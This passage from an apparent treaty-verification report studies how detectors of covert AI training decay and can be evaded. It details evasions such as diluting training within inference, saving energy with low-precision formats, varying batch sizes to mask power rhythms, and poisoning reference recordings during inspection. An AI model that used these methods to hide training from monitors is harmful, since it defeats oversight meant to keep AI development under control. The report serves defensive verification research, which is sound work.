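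The developers also removed rules that seemed out of date. The 2003 release dropped 347 of the previous 655 rules. Guerra and colleagues grouped messages by which releases caught them and found that 11% of the spam escaped almost every release. Even the best release caught only a third of this group. Most of these messages came from the earliest years. Guerra and colleagues think an older filter had probably nearly eliminated them, after which the developers stopped targeting them. Their share was rising slightly again by 2010.

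An operator could likewise return to an evasion that the verifier had stopped testing for, so a verifier should keep every known evasion in its data and its tests. Guerra and colleagues suggest running old and new filters together. This would help catch old evasions that the new filters miss, but it will raise more false alarms if an alarm from any one filter is enough to trigger the system.

### How Gmail keeps up

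Large mail providers no longer wait months between releases. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, describes filters that combine user reports with signals such as the sender's internet address and whether a bulk sender has proved its identity. When users mark a message as spam or ask for a sender's mail, they give the filters labeled examples of unwanted and wanted mail. In December 2024, Google had a language model trained on spam, phishing and malware that blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports each day, according to Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*. Wen, a product director at Google, still expected scammers to adjust and launch a second wave of attacks that season.

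Some of the improvement came from changing what the filter measures. Spammers replace letters with similar-looking ones from other alphabets, insert invisible characters and stuff messages with innocent keywords. Google (2023) built a new component for turning text into numbers, designed to handle such manipulation, and tested it for a year before describing it in public. The Hacker News' *Defense Against Spam and Malicious Emails* (2023) reports that it raised spam detection in Gmail by 38% and cut the false-alarm rate by 19.4%. The change reduced both kinds of error, whereas most retraining reduces one and increases the other. Gargiulo and Kulp's rule for short dips in a chip's current was a similar repair, although it added some false alarms.

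An email provider can change its spam filter in an emergency without anyone's consent. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) describes almost five hours in January 2026 when an overload caused many spam checks to fail. Gmail delivered the affected mail with a warning that it had not been scanned. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after ten minutes, and they switched off one of the filter's analysis features and changed other settings while the system was running. An apology was enough afterwards. If a treaty classifier stopped working for five hours, the other parties would want to know whether the operator had caused it, and they would be unlikely to accept an emergency change that only one side had seen.

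### Why shuffled tests flatter a malware detector

Malware detection offers better measurements of decay, because researchers have large collections of dated programs. In the usual test, they shuffle a collection, train a detector on most of it and test it on the rest. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and after a shuffle the training data probably contain at least one member of every family, including the newest. In real use, a detector must also classify programs from families that first appeared after it was trained.

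*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much difference this makes. It used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, to test well-known malware detectors. It scored each detector by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. When the apps were shuffled, one detector scored 0.91 and another 0.83. The same detectors scored 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

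They set three conditions for a fair test:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector may merely tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real life.

The last condition matters because alarms are less reliable when the event they detect is rare. If 90% of the apps in a test are malicious, a detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 3% of harmless apps will be correct in 99.6% of its alarms. That share falls to 75% if 10% of the apps are malicious, and to 21% if 1% are. One of the detectors had a published score of 0.99, but its makers obtained that score on a collection that was 86% malware. Hidden training would presumably be very rare among the windows that a treaty verifier checks, so results from a test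 set with equal amounts of training and inference are of little use in judging how far to trust an alarm.

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a measure they call area under time, or AUT:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k+1) + f(x_k)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1.

Here f is any performance score, such as F1, and x_1 to x_N are successive test periods. If a detector scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three periods, its AUT is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. Over 24 months without retraining, the two detectors above had AUTs of 0.58 and 0.32. A third, based on deep learning, reached 0.64, although it did worse than the best of the others in the first few months. A body that chose a workload classifier only by its accuracy at approval could likewise pick one that performs worse over its period of use.

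AUT's drawback for treaties is that it can hide a weak period. A detector that scored 0.7 in all three periods would also have an AUT of 0.7, although its worst score would be well above 0.5. A mail provider can tolerate a bad month if the year is good, but an operator who knew when a classifier was at its weakest could wait for that moment. A treaty's performance standard should therefore set a minimum for every period as well as an average.

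The workload experiments of 2026 couldn't measure this kind of decay, because the researchers made their recordings for single studies and not over several years. Their tests on unfamiliar chips only partly make up for this. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on eight types of chip and tested it on a ninth, the training data included newer chips than the one tested, unless the ninth belonged to the newest generation. Training a classifier only on older generations and testing it on the newest chips, running serving software from the same date, would give a fairer forecast.

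Retraining slows the decay but does not eliminate it. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the study, reports that detectors may not stay consistent over time even when retrained.

### Leaving hard cases to people

An ageing detector does less damage if the system can set aside its doubtful labels. Transcend, a method that Jordaney and colleagues proposed in 2017, does this by comparing each new program with the training examples of the class that the detector assigned to it. Suppose a detector labels an app harmless, but only 4 of 1,000 harmless training examples are at least as unusual for their class as the app is. The app's score is then 0.4%. If the cutoff is 5%, the system sets the label aside and passes the app to an analyst. A growing number of rejected apps also gives early warning that the detector needs retraining. In 2022 Barbero and colleagues published a successor, Transcendent,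 which gave the method a firmer theoretical basis and greatly reduced the computing it needs.

For a workload classifier, rejection would probably help more with honest drift than with evasion. New serving software would produce unusual windows, which the classifier could label "unknown" when it might otherwise have flagged them as violations. But an operator who disguises a workload as ordinary inference is trying to produce windows that look typical. An operator could also exploit rejection by running so much odd but permitted work that the verifier can't follow up every rejected window. A treaty would need a rule for the unknown windows that aren't followed up. Cheats would aim for such windows if they counted as permitted, but every software update would cause a dispute if they counted as suspicious.

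The detector's owners can't label every new sample. With active learning, they choose the ones that should improve the detector most, often those it classifies with least confidence, and have experts label them. They retrain the detector after each batch. Pendlebury and colleagues recommend comparing such methods by how much performance they preserve for a given amount of labelling, which AUT makes possible.

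A verifier would have far more chip data to label than a malware analyst has apps. Pendlebury and colleagues' collection contained about 3,600 apps a month, so an analyst who labelled 1% of them would examine 36. A datacentre with 10,000 chips produces 28.8 million 30-second windows each day, and 1% of those is 288,000. Many windows come from the same job, so the verifier could label whole jobs instead, but finding the right label would still be harder than it is for an app. An analyst can take an app apart to see what it does, while a verifier who has only a record of a chip's electric current can't examine the program that produced it, and has to trust the operator's account or inspect the site.

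Reliable labels take time even for malware. Pendlebury and colleagues called an app malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three programs, which made up about 13% of the larger archive they drew on. They ended their collection at the end of 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. If a treaty verifier also waited a year for reliable labels, its classifier would be trained only on evasion methods that were at least a year old.

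### Decay in current malware

*LAMDA* (2025) found that standard detectors still lose accuracy as the gap between training and testing grows. Its collection, made for studying drift, holds more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except for 2015. It includes 1,380 malware families and 150,000 samples that weren't grouped with any others, a reminder that new malware isn't always a variant of something familiar. About 37% of the apps are malicious, far above the 10% that Pendlebury and colleagues thought realistic, so anyone who tests a detector on the whole collection without adjusting for this will overestimate how reliable its alarms are.

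*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to study whether several kinds of evidence together age more slowly than one. It records three kinds of features for apps from the same years: what an app's files contain, what the app does when it runs in an isolated test environment, and which of its functions call which others. All three drifted, and they agreed with one another less and less as the years passed.

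Treaty proposals that combine power, temperature and network sensors rely on a similar assumption. If the sensors' results diverge over time, a rule that raises an alarm only when all of them detect training will miss more and more of it, while a rule that raises an alarm when any of them does will produce more false alarms. The disagreement could still be a useful sign that something has changed, even before anyone has labelled new examples. But the verifier shouldn't assume that a combination approved in the first year will work equally well in the fifth.

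### What a treaty verifier would lack

The most important difference between spam filtering and treaty verification is where the labels come from. Mail users report both missed spam and wrongly blocked messages, because both annoy them. A treaty operator would complain about every false alarm and never report a miss. If a verifier retrained only on the cases that came to its attention, it would be correcting almost nothing but false alarms, and the classifier would become more lenient with each version. Some of the complaints might also be false. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer hadn't tampered with the training data, but under a treaty the operator would be a main source of examples labelled "permitted". The verifier may go for years without a confirmed violation to add to the training data, and would have to find new evasions without anything like user reports.

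Commercial success rates also depend on having many opponents of uneven skill. In 2010, a good part of the spam still used methods that filters had had rules against for years, perhaps because some spammers had old software or didn't know better. These messages are easy to catch, which raises the average success rate. Reports from the first victims of a new trick also help train the filter, which protects everyone else. A treaty verifier would face only a few governments, all of them capable, so it would have neither the easy catches nor the early victims.

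A mail provider can also tolerate frequent failures. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users and blocks more than 99.9% of unwanted mail, according to Wen. If each user were sent one unwanted message a day, up to 2.5 million would still arrive daily, and most people would consider the filter excellent. If a treaty system had a 95% chance of catching any one secret training project, and four states each tried once, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 19%. A single success might be the event that the treaty existed to prevent. False accusations would also do more harm under a treaty than in mail filtering. A mail provider can protect honest mail by letting more spam through. In the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, raising the penalty for blocking an honest message from 10 points to 1,000 increased the undisguised spam that the filter missed from 94 messages to 165. Governments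 could likewise accept more missed violations to reduce false accusations, but both kinds of error would have serious consequences.

The freedom to update at will is harder to judge. It lets a firm respond to a new attack within hours, and without it Gmail would probably work about as well as SpamAssassin did in the year after a release. But it also allows serious mistakes, such as the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed millions of computers in 2024. States would be right to insist on tests before a new version replaces the old one, but testing would keep the old version in use for longer against an operator who may already know how to evade it.

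Several differences favour the verifier, however. Adding twenty words to an email takes a spammer almost no effort, whereas disguising a training run makes it much slower. There are also far fewer large datacentres than email accounts, so a verifier can follow up a doubtful result in person. Honest operators can help too. Gmail gives bulk senders guidance and tools for identifying themselves properly and keeping their mail out of the spam folder. Similarly, an operator who planned to install new serving software could warn the verifier and supply recordings in advance, so that scheduled updates could handle much of the honest drift.

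Time may be the verifier's greatest advantage. If a spam filter learns to recognise a message a week after someone has read it, that is too late. A large training run lasts for weeks or months, and disguising it makes it take longer. If the verifier keeps its recordings, it can run each new version of the classifier on old data and may discover a violation that the previous version missed. This helps more when new versions are frequent. A gap of 29 months, SpamAssassin's longest, would give a developer time to start a disguised run, finish it and use the model before anyone checked the recordings again. With a new version every month or two, the verifier might still catch the same run in progress.

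## Can a detector be built that needs less retraining?

A classifier fitted to known evasions needs an update whenever an operator invents a new one. Studies from 2026 test three ways to rely less on examples of evasion. A verifier can measure something that every training run requires, such as the energy for the backward pass. It can track the regular fluctuations that a large training run causes in a datacentre's power supply. Or it can fit a detector only to the work an operator has declared, and flag everything else. All three methods still need updates, but governments would agree on some of these much more easily than others.

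### Costs that training cannot avoid

Rahman and Tajdari expect features based on energy to matter more as evaders learn to defeat the others. But training's threefold energy cost is harder to see when an operator trains slowly and mixes the training with inference. If a share f of the text goes into training and the rest into inference, the energy used, relative to inference alone, is

(1 − f) × 1 + f × 3 = 1 + 2f.

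Training on a third of the text adds 67% to the energy used, training on a tenth adds 20%, and on a hundredth, 2%. To notice the slower runs, the verifier must know to within a few per cent how much energy the honest work should have used.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows how hard that is. On an NVIDIA A100, the energy for one arithmetic operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of this range came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic uses far more energy than 8-bit. The values themselves changed the energy by a further factor of 1.9, because a chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and multiplying zeros switches few of them. A power meter doesn't record the number format or the values, so an operator can do its declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy it saves for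 hidden work.

The researchers derived an upper limit on the hidden work, as a fraction of what the chip could do if it ran declared work at full speed all the time:

hidden work ≤ min[ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b, (1 − h) × γ ]

The left-hand expression is the energy available for hidden work, and the right-hand one is the time left on the chip. The share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up is h. Each operation of that work uses between r_low and r_high of energy, and the least energy a hidden operation can use is r_hidden. b allows for uncertainty about idle power, and γ is how much faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format.

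If the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, the measured values are r_low = 1.10, r_high = 2.19, r_hidden = 0.51, b = 0.26 and γ = 2. The worst case is h = 0.42, where the energy term is 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16 and the time term is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. The meter therefore can't rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done in total in its declared format. This limit assumes that the operator achieves the most favorable value of every quantity at once. In actual pairs of runs that used the same energy, the researchers hid up to 0.41.

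More information lowers the limit, as the next table shows. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't exclude |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two model layers the researchers tested | 0.071 |
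| The chip's idle power is that of a chip already loaded with work | 0.059 |

Re-running helps only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, because voltage changes with the clock and energy per operation changes with voltage. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1, and no method of measuring it is ready for use. Checking the re-run results looks more practical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier who knows the relevant settings can reproduce the output of current inference software bit for bit, so an operator couldn't blame a mismatch on rounding. But the two lowest figures also rest on assumptions about the hidden work, which the verifier knows least about.

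On 10,000 A100s, each with a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, the training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations described earlier would take about eleven months if the operator could hide 0.41 of each chip's capacity, and just over six years at 0.059. This rough calculation treats a datacentre as 10,000 separate chips, which Kimpson and colleagues haven't tested. It also assumes that 8-bit arithmetic is good enough for training a frontier model, which they doubt. Even so, for an operator willing to wait, only the limit of 0.059 would be a serious obstacle.

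A model can also be trained without a backward pass. A program can make small random changes to the model's parameters, run forward passes to see which changes improve the output, and move the parameters in that direction. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Li and Ding, 2026) reports that a step of this kind on a 14-billion-parameter model took only 1.16% longer than the same amount of inference. The training shared batches with ordinary requests. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes using a related method to fine-tune all the parameters of models with billions of parameters.

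The method is less promising for building a model from scratch. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that such training needs a very large number of random changes per update, which rules out the simplest versions of the method. But the paper describes a way to try far more changes at once than earlier work did. For now, a verifier can rely on the backward pass to detect the training of large new models, but not the improvement of existing ones.

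Data traffic is another feature of training that is hard to avoid. Copies of a model that train together must exchange gradients, the corrections that each copy has calculated, while copies that serve customers can work independently. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compared the two on a pair of machines with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines. Text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes a second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabyte a second. If physically enforced, it would block any evasion that needs more traffic, including methods the verifier hadn't thought of.

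They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which the machines exchange results only occasionally, here every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange was still more than 100 times the limit. The cap would be less effective against low-rank adaptation or reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, and would have no effect on training that fits inside one permitted group of chips. In this prototype, the operator's own machines reported the traffic, so an operator could have forged the numbers.

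### The rhythm of a training run

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. The power draw of the whole building rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) describes a way to detect this rhythm with a meter on the building's power supply. The method needs no access to the chips and no examples of disguised training.

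The difficulty is that the rhythm wanders. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and faults, heat and network congestion change which chip that is and how slow it runs. One standard test, which looks for a peak at a fixed frequency, detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% once the frequency drifted by 0.4 cycles a second. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches:

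1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the median for that frame.
3. Choose one frequency per frame so that the path through all the frames has the highest total strength, after a penalty for each jump in frequency.
4. Report training if the path's average score is above a threshold.

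The score is

V = (1/N) × max[ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ],

where N is the number of frames, k_j is the frequency chosen in frame j, L is the logarithm of its relative strength, and λ, the penalty for moving to the next frequency, is 1. Inference has no steady rhythm, so the best path merely joins up bits of noise. In one example it scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

All the data were simulated. The researchers took the training pattern from a published model of AI power demand, and built the inference pattern themselves without checking it against measurements. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected at least 96% of the runs whose operators did not try to hide them. The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the rate at which Rahman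 and Tajdari's software polls chips, detection fell to 33%.

The researchers then tested eight ways to hide a training run, such as adding random pauses, shifting the rhythm to another frequency, or filling the low-power phases with extra work. The tracker detected at least 95% of the five-minute windows in 43 of the 46 settings tested. Random pauses hid at most 24% of windows, at a setting that added 159% to the training time. The test of mixed workloads doesn't show how well the tracker would find a small run among a large number of customer requests. It reduced the main run's share of the power to as little as 20%, but the rest went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have rhythms of their own.

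Only one strategy hid most windows from the detector. A training program usually processes several small batches of text before each parameter update, and in this strategy the operator varies how many. The chips stay busy, but the model learns less from the same text. The researchers measured this reduction in learning on a model with 30 million parameters, so it could be different for frontier models.

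| | About one step in ten is at least eight times normal size | Step sizes vary around the normal average |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Extra compute to reach the same result | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

The tracker eventually catches most of these runs because it combines weak evidence from successive windows. For each window, let p be the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. The verifier multiplies the values of 1/(2√p) for successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical training-free window has p = 0.5 and multiplies the total by 0.71. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so five of those in a row, or 25 minutes, are enough to raise an alarm. Three of 2,000 simulated days without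 a large training run produced a false alarm.

Nearly all of the 13% of runs that escaped would probably have done so however long the verifier watched, because the evidence against them didn't grow on average. The hardest runs to detect had rhythms between about 0.9 and 1.3 cycles a second. The simulation set the rhythm at random, but an operator who knew the tracker could choose one in that range and would probably escape more often. The operator would still need nearly twice the compute, or about 1.8 times after the researchers tuned the training settings in the operator's favour.

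Power smoothing may do more to hide training than deliberate cheating does. Training's power swings are large enough to destabilise the grid, so datacentres have good reason to remove them. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that spreads swings lasting milliseconds over thirty seconds or more. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, built a 10-kilowatt prototype that smooths the load with stored energy and needs no change to the training software. Its parts cost $3,500, or about $35 million if scaled to a 100-megawatt site, which is little compared with the price of the chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that fills the pauses with extra work and that users turn on with a single setting. Smoothing may also become compulsory,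 since *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) points to grid-connection requirements that would limit the swings.

Filling the pauses hid nothing from the tracker in the simulation, but the simulation didn't include storage large enough to flatten the load. If a datacentre had such storage, the verifier could move the meter between the storage and the chips, or meter the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm as the chips' load. If the storage were inside the racks, the verifier would need at least one meter per rack instead of one per building. A treaty that relied on the tracker would therefore need to let the verifier move and add meters as datacentre design changes.

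The detector would also need a way to ignore repeating patterns that don't come from training, such as regular bursts of customer requests. Gravitational-wave researchers keep a list of frequencies that their own instruments produce, and discard signals that match it. A verifier could keep a similar list for each datacentre, but an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to produce a signal at one of those frequencies.

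### A detector that knows only declared work

In the November 2026 study of supply current, Kimpson tested Scher and Thiergart's idea of comparing a chip with recordings of approved work, using one NVIDIA H200 and 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was idling and the two phases of inference, prefill and decode (generating the answer). The detector is an isolation forest, made up of 500 decision trees that split one set of declared recordings at random. If a few splits separate a five-second window from the rest, the window is unusual and gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold so that 95% of a second set of declared recordings scored below it. The two sets of recordings together form the reference.

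The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with hidden training across five evasion strategies, although its reference contained no training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the chip was idle. The chip was running inference for only 28 minutes of that time, and the lack of alarms in so short a period is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, so nobody yet knows how often the monitor would raise false alarms when an honest operator's chip is busy. Kimpson also did not test diluted low-rank adaptation, the hardest case for earlier classifiers, or an operator who adapts to the detector. The margin was also thin, with a threshold of 0.629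 and a lowest score of 0.658 for the best-hidden run.

An alarm from this detector indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. That is the correct result under a treaty that requires operators to declare everything they run, and the alarm gives inspectors a reason to ask questions without accusing anyone of training.

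### Loud and silent failures

The detector needs a good reference, and Kimpson distinguishes two ways it can fail with a bad one. A loud failure produces alarms during declared work, so the verifier soon notices. When the reference contained only decode, for example, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A silent failure produces no such alarms and misses hidden training. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings used to fit the detector but included it in those used to set the threshold, the high scores for idling raised the threshold to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work.

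An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by training while the inspectors record. Adding 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold completely hid the best-disguised run. Adding about four minutes of training to the 57 minutes used to fit the detector hid ordinary full fine-tuning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise each recording closely enough to be sure that nothing else was running on the chip.

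They would also have to test the finished monitor by running known training and checking that it raises an alarm. The silent monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so one such test would have exposed it. The monitor corrupted with 90 seconds of training would have passed, because it still flagged over 99% of ordinary training while missing the disguised run. The test must therefore use training that is disguised as declared work as well as a real cheater would disguise it. A verifier would still need to collect new evasions, but would use them to check the detector rather than to fit it.

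The same declared work can also change from day to day. A reference made from about four minutes of decode in one session flagged 29% of decode recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run. The main reference, which covered several days, flagged 0.6% of decode on the test day. Recording over several sessions seems to handle changes that occur within a week. Kimpson's decode recordings spanned five days, so they can't show how well a reference works over months of hot weather, repairs and software updates.

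### New evasions or new permitted work?

A detector fitted to declared work doesn't need an update for a new evasion unless the evasion resembles the reference closely enough to pass, but it does need one when an operator starts a new kind of permitted work. How often that happens depends on how finely the treaty defines a kind of work, which Scher and Thiergart leave open. One kind they give as an example is inference on a particular 70-billion-parameter model, in 8-bit format, on a cluster of 128 chips. They expect questions about sport and questions about cybersecurity to produce similar sensor readings, so new customers wouldn't require new recordings, but a new model or number format might. They also expect a few workloads to occupy a large share of all chips. Kimpson's single detector covered three kinds of work, and nobody has tested one that covers fifty.

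Updates for permitted workloads are the easier ones to agree on, mainly because the operator asks for them. A company that wants to launch a new model has a commercial reason to tell the inspectors early and help them record it. Both sides watch the work run, so they know what it is and have little to argue about when they label the recording. The new work sets off alarms until the recording is finished, which gives the operator a strong reason to finish quickly.

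These incentives reverse when the update is meant to catch a new evasion. The verifier has to propose the update, perhaps based on intelligence it would rather not reveal, and an operator using the evasion benefits from any delay. Even an honest operator may object, because retraining on a new evasion can make permitted work look suspicious, as happened with prefill. Describing the evasion to all the parties would also teach it to any that hadn't thought of it.

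Even an update that is easy to agree on may be risky, because every addition widens the range of signals the detector accepts. An operator could declare so many varied workloads that the signals from hidden training fall within that range. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator might also find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours without changing its physical signature, and use the saved time for something else. To guard against this, the verifier would have to re-run samples of the declared work as well as compare signals. An operator may also suspect a rival government of recording signals slowly to delay a product.

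The method therefore suits some datacentres much better than others. A site that serves a few large models to customers might need a new recording every few months, and its operator would know the dates in advance. A research cluster may run dozens of different experiments in a day. Recording each one under supervision would be impractical, so the verifier would still need a classifier that can recognise training in workloads that were never recorded.

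## How would verifiers learn of a new evasion, and how much could be hidden first?

A verifier can retrain a classifier on a new evasion only after learning how the evasion works. In the 2026 experiments, the people who trained the classifiers had also devised the evasions, so they knew this from the start. Under a treaty, the inventor would probably be an operator with a strong reason to keep the evasion secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s, a common NVIDIA datacentre chip, could do that much training in about three days. A verifier that keeps its recordings can search them again with a better classifier, but the model may be finished by then.

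### From invention to update

The fifth round of Rahman and Tajdari's contest suggests how an evasion might start. The evader ran a copy of the classifier alongside the training. Whenever the copy's estimated probability of training reached 0.30, the evader switched to other work until it fell again. The evader also exploited how the classifier divides time into windows. Four seconds of training placed across the boundary between two five-second windows take up 40% of the ten seconds, but less than half of either window. Tactics like these led to the 6% detection rate in that round.

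An operator could develop a new evasion without using monitored chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would bring large collections of chips into monitored datacentres, but owners could keep groups of fewer than 16 H100s elsewhere. Such a group would be enough for experiments on the scale of Rahman and Tajdari's.

Once the method works, the operator moves it to a monitored datacentre. If it works there too, the classifier raises no alarm, so the first hint has to come from another source. The verifier then needs enough detail to reproduce the evasion on its own chips and make recordings for retraining the classifier. These can be made quickly. Gargiulo and Kulp's 170 recordings of each strategy total 14 minutes of signal, and Rahman and Tajdari's whole collection, including 421 runs of disguised training, took about 117 GPU-hours. New classifier features take longer to devise, but engineers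 who knew how the evasion worked could probably have a candidate update within days or weeks. The longer delays are likely to come before this, while only the operator knows of the evasion, and after it, while the parties test and approve the new version.

### Where the first report could come from

The technical body could employ a standing red team to defeat the classifier before an operator does. This need not cost much, since Rahman and Tajdari produced 20 strategy families by themselves. The number of evasions such a team would miss is harder to know. The hardest strategy in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests was a version of one that Rahman and Tajdari had already published, so the overlap between the two studies is not evidence that the list is nearly complete.

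Verifiers could roughly estimate how many evasions remain undiscovered by having two red teams search separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 evasions, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's evasions. If it has also found half of all evasions, there are 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate would probably be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy evasions and miss the hard ones.

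A public contest would bring in more people with more varied ideas. Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their workloads, and both Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson have published their recordings. Contestants can use the recordings to build better detectors, but they need a chip with a probe attached to test a new evasion. Both studies that used a current probe ran on an H200 hosted by Amodo Design, which provides instrumented chips for security research, so an organiser could give contestants remote access to similar machines. One chip can't show how an evasion behaves across thousands, but a public computing centre might help with that. Switzerland's Alps, for example, has more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips and has already been used to train an open language model.

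Such a contest might be illegal under the treaty it was meant to support. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would undermine verification, and bars the parties from funding, teaching or publishing any such research that the technical body classes as banned. The technical body could instead class work on evasions as "controlled" and let it continue under monitoring, but that arrangement fits a small licensed team better than an open competition. Publishing a winning entry would also reveal the evasion to every operator before the classifier could detect it. Software researchers deal with this problem by giving the maker of a flawed program time to fix it before they publish the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, allows 90 days.

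Rewards for reporting evasions might attract people who would otherwise sell what they find. The Zero Day Initiative has bought software flaws from independent researchers since 2005 and passes them to the makers before publishing them. But a government prepared to use 10,000 H100s for secret training could easily outbid a treaty body's reward fund. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, so 10,000 would cost more than $300 million.

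Red teams, contests and rewards can all produce a working evasion method, but they don't show whether anyone is using it. To find that out, the verifier needs informants close to the project. Disguised training requires engineers, and at least some of them must know what they are disguising. The draft would protect anyone who reports "evasion of verification", cancel confidentiality agreements that would prevent reporting, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and think they could start within a year, with reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Baker and colleagues favour a formal programme that the operator's government agrees to, partly because regular meetings with staff would be hard to arrange without one.

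These judgements are about how easily governments could set up a programme, so we can infer little from them about how many people would use it. Suppose that 50 engineers know about a disguised training run and that each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any given year. The chance of at least one report is about 40% over a year, but only 4% in the first month. Inspectors could also interview staff, who may give something away without meaning to. Scher and Thiergart propose holding the interviews in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety.

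Intelligence agencies can work without the operator's cooperation. Baker and colleagues write that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. They would leave spying to governments, because an international agency that spied would expose its member states to new risks. States with weak intelligence services could rely on findings from states with stronger ones. But an intelligence report may identify a site without explaining how the evasion works, and an agency may withhold the details engineers would need to reproduce it in order to protect its source. Such a report may justify an inspection, but it would not provide enough information to retrain a classifier.

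An advantage of odd sensor readings is that the verifier already has the recording. Kimpson's detector caught hidden training even though it was fitted only to declared work. A verifier could run a similar detector alongside the classifier and investigate when it flags work that the classifier accepts. Someone would still have to find out what the chip was doing, and Kimpson lists how often to investigate an alarm as one of the questions a verifier must settle.

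In the draft treaty, inspectors have continuous access to declared datacentres. For any other suspected site, they would need a challenge inspection. This requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. If the council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Officials may watch the site and search vehicles in the meantime, but this would not stop an operator from deleting a training program. Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

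### Why a government might keep an evasion secret

Governments may well find evasions before the technical body does, and they have reasons not to report them. They already face a similar choice with software flaws. When a United States agency discovers a flaw unknown to a program's maker, officials decide case by case whether to disclose it, under a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Disclosing the flaw lets the maker fix it, which makes everyone safer, but keeping it secret lets the government use it against adversaries. The National Security Agency (NSA) may leave a flaw open if it believes only the United States can exploit it, and it calls such flaws NOBUS ("nobody but us").

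An undisclosed evasion would give the finder the option of training in secret, but it would give the same option to any rival that also found it. Let V be the value of the option to the finder, r the chance that a rival has the evasion or will find it, and L the harm if the rival uses it. A government that considers nothing else will keep the secret if

V > r × L.

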